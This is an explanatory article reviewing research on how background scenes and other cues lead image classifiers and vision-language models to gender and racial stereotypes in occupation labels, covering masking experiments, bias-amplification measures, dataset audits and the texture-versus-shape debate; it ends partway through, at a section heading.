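# How background scenes lead vision models to demographic stereotypes about occupations

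## Occupation recognition and the use of scenes as evidence

Occupation recognition is the task of assigning a job label to a person shown in an image. Vision models, which learn from example images to produce labels or text, can do this using the person's clothes, tools and posture. They can also use scene context, which is everything in the image outside the person, including the place, its layout and the objects in it. Scenes help because people tend to do a given job in a given kind of place, but scenes also correlate with demographics. If most of the people in a model's training photographs of boardrooms are men, and most of those in its photographs of nurseries are women, the model may label people by the room they are in, and the label will follow a stereotype.

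Job labels reach the public mainly through image tagging, captioning and search. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines image tagging as applying tags that describe the salient contents of an image. Developers use it to describe pictures for blind and low-vision users, to group and search photo libraries, and to help search engines find images by content. Captioning systems put the same information into sentences. Because people read these outputs, a system that regularly tags female doctors "nurse" does harm even when nobody loses a job over it. Katzman and colleagues call this a representational harm, which affects the standing of a whole group.

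Newer systems answer questions about a picture directly. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, describe a visually impaired user asking an assistant to find the doctor in the room, and the assistant picking out only the man in scrubs. They also list hiring support among current uses, where a wrong label could do someone much more harm.

### Early systems used the scene on purpose

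Researchers working on occupation recognition in the early 2010s used a person's surroundings as evidence of their job. In *What Do You Do?*, Shao, Li and Fu (2013) describe a 2011 method by Song and colleagues that located clothing in the hat, torso and shoulder regions, then added simple visual features of the foreground and background to improve accuracy. The method worked on one person at a time, in a nearly frontal pose.

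Shao and colleagues wanted to recognise the occupations of several people in a photograph, whatever their poses. They gathered more than 7,000 images of 14 occupations from search engines and social networks, favouring occupations recognisable from hats and uniforms. Their system described each person by attributes such as the colour and cut of their clothes. They also treated the background as an attribute, reasoning that athletes play in stadiums while chefs and doctors work indoors. The system then labelled everyone in a photograph jointly, so a person standing beside a seated customer was more likely to be labelled a waiter.

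They scored each method by average precision, which rises as a system ranks images of the right job above the rest. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Occupation | "Background" features alone | Song and colleagues' method | Shao and colleagues' full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 31.7 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Soldier | 31.5 | 60.1 | 75.1 |
| Soccer player | 28.8 | 48.2 | 60.5 |
| Doctor | 9.6 | 44.9 | 49.7 |
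| Teacher | 7.8 | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| Average of all labels | 15.4 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

With 15 labels (the 14 jobs plus "customer") and equal numbers of each, a random ranking would score about 7%. The background features carried information about lawyers and soldiers but almost none about teachers. These figures probably overstate the scene's contribution, because Shao and colleagues computed the background features from the entire image, including the person. A soldier's uniform may account for part of that 31.5%.

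They did not report results for men and women separately. The project's web page, *Social Media Analytics*, lists demographics and clothing as parts of the method, which suggests that a link between a job and a demographic group seemed at the time like another useful signal.

### The models in use now

Engineers no longer design clothing features by hand. Current models learn their own features from examples, and three families matter for what follows.

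A convolutional network builds its features from small neighbouring regions of the image. Early layers respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later layers combine these responses until a single unit draws on much of the image.

A vision transformer divides the image into patches. In each layer, a calculation called attention combines information across the patches, so a patch of someone's sleeve and a patch of the far wall can interact from the first layer.

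A vision-language model either matches images with text or generates answers about images. CLIP is a family of matching models trained to place an image close to its caption in a shared space. Given a photograph and a list of phrases such as "a photo of a doctor", a CLIP model returns the closest phrase. Models that generate answers usually join an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a large language model through a connecting module. The encoder can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, so vision-language models overlap with those two families.

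None of these designs separates the person's pixels from the room's, so both affect the answer unless someone crops the picture.

Vision models often identify occupations correctly. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) covers 22 open models, tested on a selected set of 11,000 photographs from 11 occupations.

 Average accuracy ran from 86% to 93%, depending on the model series.

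### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and proxies

A model's high accuracy does not show which cues it used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Position and shape both predicted the training labels perfectly, so nothing in those images could have led the network to use shape instead.

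Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that scores well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. In their best-known photographic example, models recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach.

A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, a term with more than one meaning. To a statistician, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that way. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that framed spurious correlations causally. Far more common were the objections that a correlation would not generalise to new data (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Other objections were that the correlation was harmful (80) or that a human would not use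 it (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

For vision models, the most practical definition of a spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but fails in other cases the model must handle. A proxy is a cue that stands in for an attribute because the two are correlated, as a kitchen may stand in for "woman".

### When fair evidence becomes a fault

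Nearly every scene cue is spurious in the statistician's sense, because the scene does not cause the occupation. An operating theatre does not make anyone a surgeon, but a model that ignored it would lose good evidence, so lack of causation cannot be the only objection to using scene cues. Bell and Wang make a similar point about the moon, which affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness does not cause tides, but a model could predict tides from it reasonably well.

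Using the scene as evidence becomes a problem when a model gives it more weight than what is visible about the person, such as when it fails to recognise a cleaner holding a mop because the setting is an operating theatre. It is also a problem when the model infers gender or race from the scene, for example by choosing "man" or "woman" based on the room, or when it assigns different jobs to people in the same room because of their gender or race.

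Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, offer a standard for ambiguous pictures. A model may decline to choose, or it may lean towards one answer if the image holds a relevant cue, such as a business suit, provided that it leans equally for every gender and skin colour. Under this standard, a model may treat an operating theatre as evidence. However, a model that labelled every cleaner in the theatre a surgeon would also pass, as long as it did so for men and women alike. Catching that mistake requires a different test, such as a background swap, which replaces the scene but keeps the person.

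The dispute is harder to settle when a correlation holds in the world at large. Bell and Wang describe image generators that answer a request for a "CEO" with suited men in boardrooms. Most chief executives of large American companies are men, so the objection that the correlation will fail on new data is weak here. The remaining objection is about harm, and it depends on whether a model should reproduce the present distribution of jobs. Recognition is an easier case than generation because a photograph shows a particular person, and statistics about executives in general are a poor reason to mislabel her when her own appearance is visible.

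### Two routes to a stereotype

A scene can influence a model's guess about a person's gender. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that associates snowboards with men and therefore tags female snowboarders as men. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), maps of the image regions that most influenced a gender classifier sometimes highlighted an oven or a bed instead of the person. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that classifiers given only the background, or only a list of objects, predicted gender labels well above chance.

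A model can also guess a person's job from scene and gender together. For example, a hospital corridor and scrubs can narrow the answer to "doctor" or "nurse", and the model then chooses between them based on the person's apparent gender. Fraser and Kiritchenko tested for this with generated images. For each of 20 ambiguous work situations, they made four near-identical pictures, of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man, and asked four vision-language models released in 2023 to choose between two jobs. In nearly every pair, one job employs a larger share of men in the United States and the other a larger share of women. All four models chose the male-dominated job significantly more often for men. They tended to label men in scrubs as doctors and women in scrubs as nurses, and to label men with headsets as systems administrators and women with headsets as receptionists.

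Those individual cases rest on few images, so the overall difference is the more reliable finding. The design also holds the scene almost constant, so it isolates the effect of the person's appearance but cannot measure how much the scene contributed. For race, Fraser and Kiritchenko asked about social status instead of jobs. Three of the four models tended to assign higher status to white people, and the difference between Black and white subjects was significant in two of the models.

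One repair is to hide the background, which removes the cue when a model infers gender from the room. This may do little for the nurse in scrubs, and could even give gender more influence because the model has less other evidence to use.

### What gender labels record

Nearly all of these experiments use perceived gender, the gender an annotator assigns from a person's appearance, which may differ from the person's identity. Most datasets record it as man or woman, and *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) still relies on these binary labels. *VisoGender* (2023), a test set of 690 images covering 23 occupations, labels perceived gender presentation. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the FACET dataset, which has about 32,000 photographs and more than 50,000 people labelled for occupation, gender, hair and skin tone.

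Katzman and colleagues object that a binary gender classifier assumes that gender shows in a person's appearance and that only two genders exist. "Accuracy" at gender classification therefore means agreement with annotators. Annotators also bring their own stereotypes, which earlier work cited by Fraser and Kiritchenko found in the human annotations of COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs. If an annotator wrote "man" because of the truck in the picture, a model that predicts "man" from the truck will be scored as correct.

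### A worked example: the boardroom

A modest imbalance in training data can turn into a fixed rule. Suppose a hypothetical training set has 1,000 photographs, 600 of men and 400 of women. Boardrooms appear in 20% of the photographs of men and 5% of the photographs of women, so the set shows 120 men and 20 women in boardrooms. Men are then 86% of the people in boardrooms (120 of 140).

If a model can use only the room as evidence and always picks the likelier answer, it labels all 140 people "man". The skew grows from 86% in the data to 100% in the output. This is an instance of bias amplification, in which a model's outputs link a label to a group more strongly than its training data does. The skew grows because the model has to give a single answer, and it would stay at 86% if the model reported "86% likely a man" instead.

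Including equal numbers of men and women would not fix this. With 500 of each and the same boardroom rates (20% of men and 5% of women), 100 men and 25 women would appear in boardrooms, so men would still make up 80% of the people shown there.

Real models also use the person's appearance, and the room shifts the odds that appearance alone would give. In the original 1,000 photographs, the odds of "man" start at 3 to 2. If someone's appearance is three times as common among women as among men, the odds fall to 1 to 2 and the model answers "woman". A boardroom is four times as common in men's photographs as in women's. If room and appearance vary independently within each gender, adding the boardroom multiplies the odds by four, to 2 to 1, and the model answers "man" for the same person.

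Boardrooms appear in this literature mostly as an illustration. Fraser and Kiritchenko mention a woman in a boardroom whom others take for a secretary, but their test image for "CEO or secretary" shows a person in business clothes holding a coffee, and they did not vary the room. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, did build a gender test around scenes. Their training images place men on construction sites and women in kitchens, while their test images include all four combinations of gender and scene equally often.

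Equal test groups matter because an average can hide the failure. In the boardroom example, the model is right for 86% of the people in boardrooms and wrong for every woman there. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, reveals the failure because it is zero here. Zaazou and Thomas report a similar but smaller gap on Waterbirds, a standard test in which a model must tell water birds from land birds against matching and mismatched backgrounds. CLIP, with no extra training for the task, averaged 74.5% accuracy, but its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

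## What counts of photographs show about gender and background

The boardroom example used invented numbers. Researchers have made similar counts for several real photo collections, and many of the skews they found match familiar stereotypes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *REVISE*, ran an automatic scene classifier over COCO and sorted its photographs into 16 broad kinds of place. Photographs of women more often showed shopping and dining scenes, furniture and kitchen appliances, while those of men more often showed sports fields, snow, water and vehicles. Simple counts miss some skews. In OpenImages, another large public collection, men and women appear with organs (the musical instrument) about equally often, but the men tend to be playing them while the women are often only nearby.

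The gender labels behind such counts also have faults. Many people in OpenImages are too small for anyone to tell their gender, yet annotators marked 69% of these people as male, especially in sports fields and parks. Part of the link between men and sports fields therefore comes from the annotators. Researchers using COCO usually take gender from the captions. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) checked 5,413 of these caption labels against annotators' judgements. The two contradicted each other for only 1.4% of images, but another 32.3% had no reliable single gender label, for reasons such as the person being too small or the image showing both men and women.

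### Guessing gender from part of a photograph

Counting works only for things that someone has labelled. For *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues instead trained a convolutional network to tell images labelled "female" from images labelled "male" after hiding part of each image. They trained a separate copy for each kind of masking and tested it on new images masked the same way. If the network still does better than guessing, whatever remains visible must carry information about the gender label.

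They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "female" image as more likely female than a random "male" image. Random guessing would score 50%. Men make up 69.2% of the labelled images in COCO and 62.9% in OpenImages, but the masking tests gave similar results on gender-balanced sets.

| What the classifier received | COCO AUC (%) | OpenImages AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 93.4 | 81.2 |
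| Person only, on black | 92.7 | – |
| Scene, with the person's silhouette filled in | 79.6 | – |
| Scene, with a box covering the whole person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| White silhouette on black | 74.8 | – |
| White box on black | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| List of labelled objects | 75.4 | 63.3 |
| Average colour of the image | 58.0 | 59.1 |

Removing the background from COCO images lowered the classifier's score by less than one point. When the person is clearly visible, the background adds almost nothing to a gender guess. The 70.8% shows that the background does carry information, but most of it duplicates what the person's appearance provides. The background could matter more in photographs where the person is small, turned away or partly hidden.

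### How much of the score is scenery

The scenery accounts for only part of the 79.6% and 70.8% scores. A filled-in silhouette still shows hair length, clothing and posture, and a white silhouette with no background scores 74.8%. A box hides the outline but still shows the person's size and position, and it scores 58.0% with the background blacked out.

A rough calculation suggests that COCO's scenery alone would give an AUC of about 69%, so the box explains little of the 70.8% result. The calculation assumes that the classifier's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each gender, and that the box and the scenery give independent evidence. Under these assumptions, the squared distances between the curves add up, so the box's part can be subtracted from the total. Subtracting 58.0 from 70.8 directly would not give the scenery's share, because AUC points do not add.

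In OpenImages, by contrast, the bare box scores 62.2%, almost as much as the box with the scene around it (63.1%), and the same calculation gives only about 55% for the scenery. These estimates are rough, because the independence assumption is doubtful in both cases: people on a sports field usually look small.

Researchers have also reported conflicting results on whether women or men take up more of the image in COCO. Meister and colleagues found that women take up 18% of the image on average and men 13%. Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite, with men at 27% and women at 14%. The classifier can use a size difference in either direction, but the conflicting results are a reason not to read a social meaning into the difference.

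### Colour, objects and a second collection

The colour result uses three numbers per image, the average levels of red, green and blue. Meister and colleagues suggest that these averages help predict gender because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many photographs of women show a light-skinned person close up. If so, average colour reflects skin and clothing as well as background. Colour also accounts for most of the gender information left in very blurred pictures. When the team shrank COCO images to 28 by 28 pixels, the classifier scored 61.9% in colour and 51.9% in greyscale.

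For the object test, the classifier received only a list of which of COCO's 80 labelled objects were present in each image. Skateboards, ties and snowboards pointed most strongly to men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears to women. The classifier scored 72.1% with only the 14 most gendered objects, and still scored 66.8% with 30 objects picked at random. This test also measures more than the background, because people wear ties and carry handbags. That may be why the classifier scored higher with the object list than with the scene when the person was boxed out.

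The team also trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on the other to see whether the cues were specific to just one. In this test, the scores for classifiers trained and tested on the same collection differ slightly from those in the main test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Whole image (%) | Scene with person boxed out (%) | Bare box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 93.4 | 70.7 | 58.3 |
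| COCO | OpenImages | 91.2 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| OpenImages | COCO | 76.4 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| OpenImages | OpenImages | 81.2 | 63.3 | 59.7 |

Every score is above 50%, and Meister and colleagues conclude that gender cues may be common across visual datasets. For scenery, the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. With the person boxed out, the classifier trained on COCO lost ten points when tested on OpenImages, where it did worse than a classifier that saw only the box. Much of what it learned from COCO's scenes therefore seems specific to that dataset.

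In the whole-image column, the classifier trained on COCO did better on OpenImages than the one trained on OpenImages itself. A low AUC can therefore reflect poor training, so each AUC is best read as a minimum for how much information the images contain.

All of these experiments measure photographs. The classifier was trained to predict gender, so it learned whatever predicted gender. A model that learns job labels from the same photographs might use the same cues or ignore them, and *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* does not claim that it would use them.

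### Skin colour and scenes

COCO has few photographs of darker-skinned people. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had annotators label 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Of those people, 61.0% were lighter-skinned, 8.1% were darker-skinned, and the rest had no clear label. Only 226 images, or 1.4%, were of darker-skinned women.

Some scenes and objects also vary with skin colour. Wang and colleagues found that lighter-skinned people in COCO were more likely to appear in homes and hotels, and darker-skinned people in outdoor transport scenes. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky found that lighter-skinned people appeared in about seven times as many images as darker-skinned people, but sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appeared more than 13 times as often with lighter-skinned people.

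These differences were of little use to a classifier. When the same researchers filled in every person's silhouette with the image's average colour, a network distinguished "lighter" from "darker" images with an AUC of 55.4% (± 4.9 points), compared with 79.6% for gender. In COCO, scene may well be less strongly linked to skin colour than to gender, but the test had only about 1,100 images of darker-skinned people and could have missed a moderate link.

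### Bias amplification

In the boardroom example, the model amplified a skew in its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard measure of bias amplification. The paper used imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with the activity and who is doing it. Some of the activities, such as coaching and serving, are close to occupations.

For each activity, they calculated a bias score, which is one gender's share of the people doing it:

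bias(cooking, woman) = women cooking ÷ (women cooking + men cooking)

They calculated this score once from the training labels and again from the model's predictions on new images. For each activity, they took the gender with more than half of the training images and subtracted its first score from its second. Amplification is the average of these differences across activities.

In the training images, 67% of the people cooking were women and 33% men. In the model's predictions, the shares were 84% and 16%, so the amplification for cooking was about 17 percentage points. The paper's abstract says that cooking is "over 33%" more likely to involve women than men in the training set and that the model raises this to 68%. Those figures are the gaps between the two shares (67 minus 33, and 84 minus 16), but they are easy to misread as the share of women.

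Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5.0 points across 212 imSitu activities and 3.6 points across 66 COCO objects. It was larger where the training data was already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points among imSitu activities in which one gender held at least 70% of the images. Men's share of the people "serving" fell from 40% in the training data to 12% in the predictions.

The model was given the whole photograph, including the person, and predicted the activity and the gender together. The cooking result therefore cannot show whether the kitchen led the model to predict "woman" or the woman led it to predict "cooking".

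### What later work found about the measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in the 2017 measure. One is that it doesn't account for how many men and women the collection contains. Men make up about 71% of the people in COCO overall but only 56% of those in photographs with ovens, so ovens are linked to women. The measure counts ovens as linked to men because 56% is more than half. The model strengthened the link to women by predicting fewer men with ovens, but the measure recorded a fall in bias.

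The measure also mixes two kinds of error. In COCO photographs with keyboards, men's share rose from 70% in training to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two possible causes:

- **From object to gender:** among images that really contained a keyboard, the model answered "man" for 78%, against a true figure of 70%.
- **From gender to object:** among images of men, the model reported a keyboard in 0.20%, against a true figure of 0.32%.

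The model predicted too few keyboards for men, so the amplification came from its gender predictions. Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measure scores the two directions separately and accounts for the overall number of men and women. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) adopted it for those reasons, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends the directional approach to image captions.

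Wang and Russakovsky also reanalysed the original COCO result. The 2017 model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the test images, although men appeared in only 71.2%. When they adjusted the cut-off so that the two rates matched, average amplification by the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so most of the reported average came from a general tendency to predict "man". The average can still be near zero when individual objects' links to gender change in opposite directions, because those changes cancel out.

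The directional measure gives better evidence about surroundings. Wang and Russakovsky trained a network to predict both objects and gender, first on ordinary COCO images and then with the people partly or fully masked. Amplification from objects to gender rose from 0.027 when the person was visible to 0.049 when fully masked. A model required to predict gender relies more on the surroundings when less of the person is visible. They suggest removing gender prediction where an application does not need it, which would also remove this kind of error.

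Another weakness is that the 2017 measure and Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure both read zero, whatever the model does, when each labelled object appears equally often with men and with women. The labels then have no skew to amplify. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) selected 6,156 COCO images balanced in this way for 12 objects and trained a vision transformer on them. They then estimated how much each pixel contributed to the model's gender predictions. Pixels outside the person accounted for 46% of the total, and in an example image the model focused on unlabelled skis and ski poles as they masked more of the person.

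The 46% is approximate. When the team covered the person with a blank box, the share from outside the box rose only to 49%, so about half of the estimated contribution came from the blank box itself. The model may have been using the box's size and position, as in the COCO masking tests, or the pixel estimates may be imprecise. Tokas and colleagues propose a measure based on how well one label predicts the other, which did rise as they masked more of the person.

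None of these measures tests whether the training data is a fair standard. A model that reproduces a skewed collection exactly has zero amplification.

### Collections gathered from the web

COCO is small by current standards, and people wrote its captions by hand. Developers now train vision-language models on hundreds of millions of images gathered automatically from websites, along with whatever text accompanied them.

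Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, examined Google Conceptual Captions, an early collection of this kind with about 3.3 million images. Annotators labelled 35,347 people in a sample. They judged gender and ethnicity from a crop of the person, which limited the scene's influence on those labels. Of these people, 63.6% were labelled as men and 35.1% as women, and 62.5% were labelled as White. The annotators marked 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men as doing sports.

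COCO has 2.0 men for every woman, and Conceptual Captions has 1.8. COCO also has 7.5 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned person, compared with 5.1 in Conceptual Captions. Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions is less balanced than COCO because its gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points, compared with 23.7 in COCO. However, COCO's annotators left far more people without a gender label, which shrinks its gap. These counts therefore do not show that automatic collection made the imbalance worse.

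A much larger audit covers LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images and captions used to train versions of CLIP. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label almost 200 million people in 107.5 million images. About 42% were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifiers found no clear sign of race or ethnicity for more than half of the people.

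In images whose captions contained crime-related words, men's share was 57% higher than in the whole collection, Black people's was 51% higher and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher. White and East Asian people's shares were both 22% lower.

Girrbach and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe each person, then looked for topics that stood out for each group. Military topics and weapons stood out for Middle Eastern men, markets for Southeast Asian women and management for White men. These topics are the audit's closest measure of settings by race. The model may have added its own stereotypes to the descriptions, although the team found few crime-related words in them.

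The audit then tests whether skews in the data predict skews in models. For each of 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", the team calculated the proportion of women in images whose captions contained the word. They compared this with how much closer a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed the word to images of women than to images of men. A straight-line fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation across words, depending on the test images used. It explained about 64% for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which were trained on parts of a larger LAION collection.

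This is a correlation across words, and the team did not retrain a model on altered data to see whether its bias changed. But it does connect a collection's contents to the behaviour of models trained on it, which the masking experiments on COCO could not do. The correlation is for gender and relies on captions, so a boardroom that is visible in the photograph but missing from the caption is not counted. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with images of people who were not White.

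## How reliance on scenes differs from reliance on texture

Texture is fine, repeated surface detail, such as fur, brick or woven cloth, that shows in even a small patch of an image. A scene is a region of the picture and contains shapes and colours as well as textures, so a model could ignore texture completely and still label people by the room they are in. "Texture bias" therefore does not account for reliance on scenes, although it became a common explanation for the mistakes convolutional networks make after researchers reported in 2018 that these networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

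### Edits that separate the cues

Researchers test whether a model uses a cue by altering it, keeping the rest of the image as constant as they can, and checking how the model's answers change. Suppose a photograph shows a female judge in a black robe sitting at the bench of a wood-panelled courtroom.

| Edit | What it changes | What it keeps | The judge's photograph afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
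| Patch shuffling | Shape and layout | Texture, colour | Squares of robe, face and panelling in random order |
| Smoothing | Texture | Shape, layout, most colour | A clear figure at a clear bench, with flat brown walls |
| Greyscale | Colour | Shape, layout, texture | The same picture in greys |
| Background swap | The kind of place | The person | The same woman in a kitchen |
| Control swap | The particular place | The person, the kind of place | The same woman in another courtroom |

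Shuffling, smoothing and greyscale alter the whole picture. If a model answers "judge" for a photo of a woman in a courtroom but stops once the patches are shuffled, it may have been using the woman's outline or the courtroom's layout, and we can't tell which from this test. Swapping the background separates the woman from the room, but it changes the room's textures, shapes and colours together.

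None of these edits completely removes texture or shape while leaving the other intact. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured how much texture and shape remained in 800 ImageNet photographs after several edits. ImageNet contains over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals. The paper's preferred smoothing method, a bilateral filter, averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which flattens surfaces but keeps strong edges. By the paper's measures, it left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. Ordinary blurring left 35% of the texture but only 66% of the shape. Cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the squares left the texture score unchanged and reduced the shape score to 18%.

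Swapping the background can also introduce faults. The bench hides the lower half of the judge's body, so her cut-out ends at the waist, and courtroom lighting may look wrong in a kitchen. A model might fail on the edited picture only because of these faults. Placing her in a second courtroom creates similar faults without changing the kind of place, so the difference between the model's results on the two swaps is better evidence of scene reliance than its result on the kitchen picture alone.

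### The claim that networks prefer texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made "cue-conflict" images, in which shape and texture belong to different categories. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures. They then used style transfer to repaint each object with the texture of another category, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to networks, and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

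People chose the shape in 95.9% of those answers. The output of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, matched the shape in 22.1% and the texture in 77.9%.

The training photographs seem to be largely responsible for networks' reliance on texture. A network that could combine information only within windows of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, so networks had little need to learn whole shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

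The 77.9% figure mixes reliance on an object's surface with reliance on whatever surrounds the object. The original objects stood on plain white rather than in a real scene, but style transfer covered the white area with the new texture too. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture category therefore filled much more of the image than the shape category did. A network that ignored the cat and classified its surroundings would have answered "elephant", and that answer would have counted as a preference for texture.

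They also object that the texture images carried colour and fragments of shape, so an answer that matched the "texture" category might not have come from texture. Their other objection is that the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have biased them towards shape.

### What networks lose without each cue

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of forcing models to choose between cues. They used 50 ordinary photographs from each of 16 categories and calculated how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Twenty people did the same task. Shuffling the squares of a three-by-three grid disrupts global shape, the whole outline, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up local shape, the form of individual parts.

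| Share of original accuracy kept (%) | Texture smoothed | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (a vision transformer version) | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture but were trained differently, so a model's biases, including gender bias, may not come from its architecture alone.

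The 80% and 28% figures are only partly comparable because the edits were not equally severe. The filter removed about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle removed more than four-fifths of the shape. Stronger smoothing would presumably have reduced the network's accuracy more. Still, the result shows that a network can recognise most objects after much of the fine surface detail is removed, which would be surprising if texture were its main cue.

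Shuffling shows much less about scenes because it breaks up the background along with the object, so part of the loss could come from the scrambled surroundings. In the judge's photograph, it would scatter the bench and chair as well as the woman.

### Doubts about cue-conflict tests

Researchers still use the 2018 images widely, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images do not show both cues clearly. When people tried to name the texture category, their agreement was 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

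The usual score is the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises neither. A model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The usual procedure also limits which labels count. When Kim and colleagues allowed ImageNet-trained models to answer with any label, the models' top answer matched the shape category in 4% of the images, the texture category in 21%, and neither in most of them.

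Their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten are categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive repeating pattern, such as brain coral. For each image, a model earns 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct label, so a correct label in second place earns a half. The average over the shape images is the model's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Its preference is then:

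texture preference = texture sensitivity ÷ (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Human agreement on the texture images rose to 0.80. The 0.49 means the network handles clear examples of each cue about equally well. Kim and colleagues chose the categories to balance the two cues, so the score doesn't show that texture decides half of the network's answers on ordinary photographs.

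Together, the newer experiments leave little support for a strong, general texture bias. They also don't measure reliance on scenes, because none of them changes an object's surroundings while keeping the object intact.

### The background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did make that change. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, with 450 test photographs in each. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, so a bird would get another bird's background. In another, it came from a random class. The difference between these versions is the background gap:

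background gap = accuracy with matching backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

The results for two copies of ResNet-50 show why the subtraction matters.

| Accuracy (%) | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a matching background | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a random background | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| **Background gap (points)** | **6.0** | **14.3** |
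| Background with the object removed | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The model trained on all of ImageNet scored 19.9 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photographs. It lost 13.9 of those points even when the background matched, so cutting and pasting probably caused most of the drop. The remaining 6.0 points reflect the wrong kind of background.

The two copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but one had more than twice the background gap of the other. Across all the models, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the narrower training led to more reliance on backgrounds, but they found that training on randomised backgrounds reduced that reliance.

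Backgrounds carry plenty of information about these classes. Models trained only on pictures with the object removed reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Even with the object visible, the researchers could find a background that led a model to predict the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. That figure is a worst case, because they searched for the most misleading background for each object.

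They also report that models need the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. This figure counts images that a model classified correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background. It probably overstates how often models need the background, because it doesn't control for the damage done by pasting.

### Removing the scene, or making it stranger

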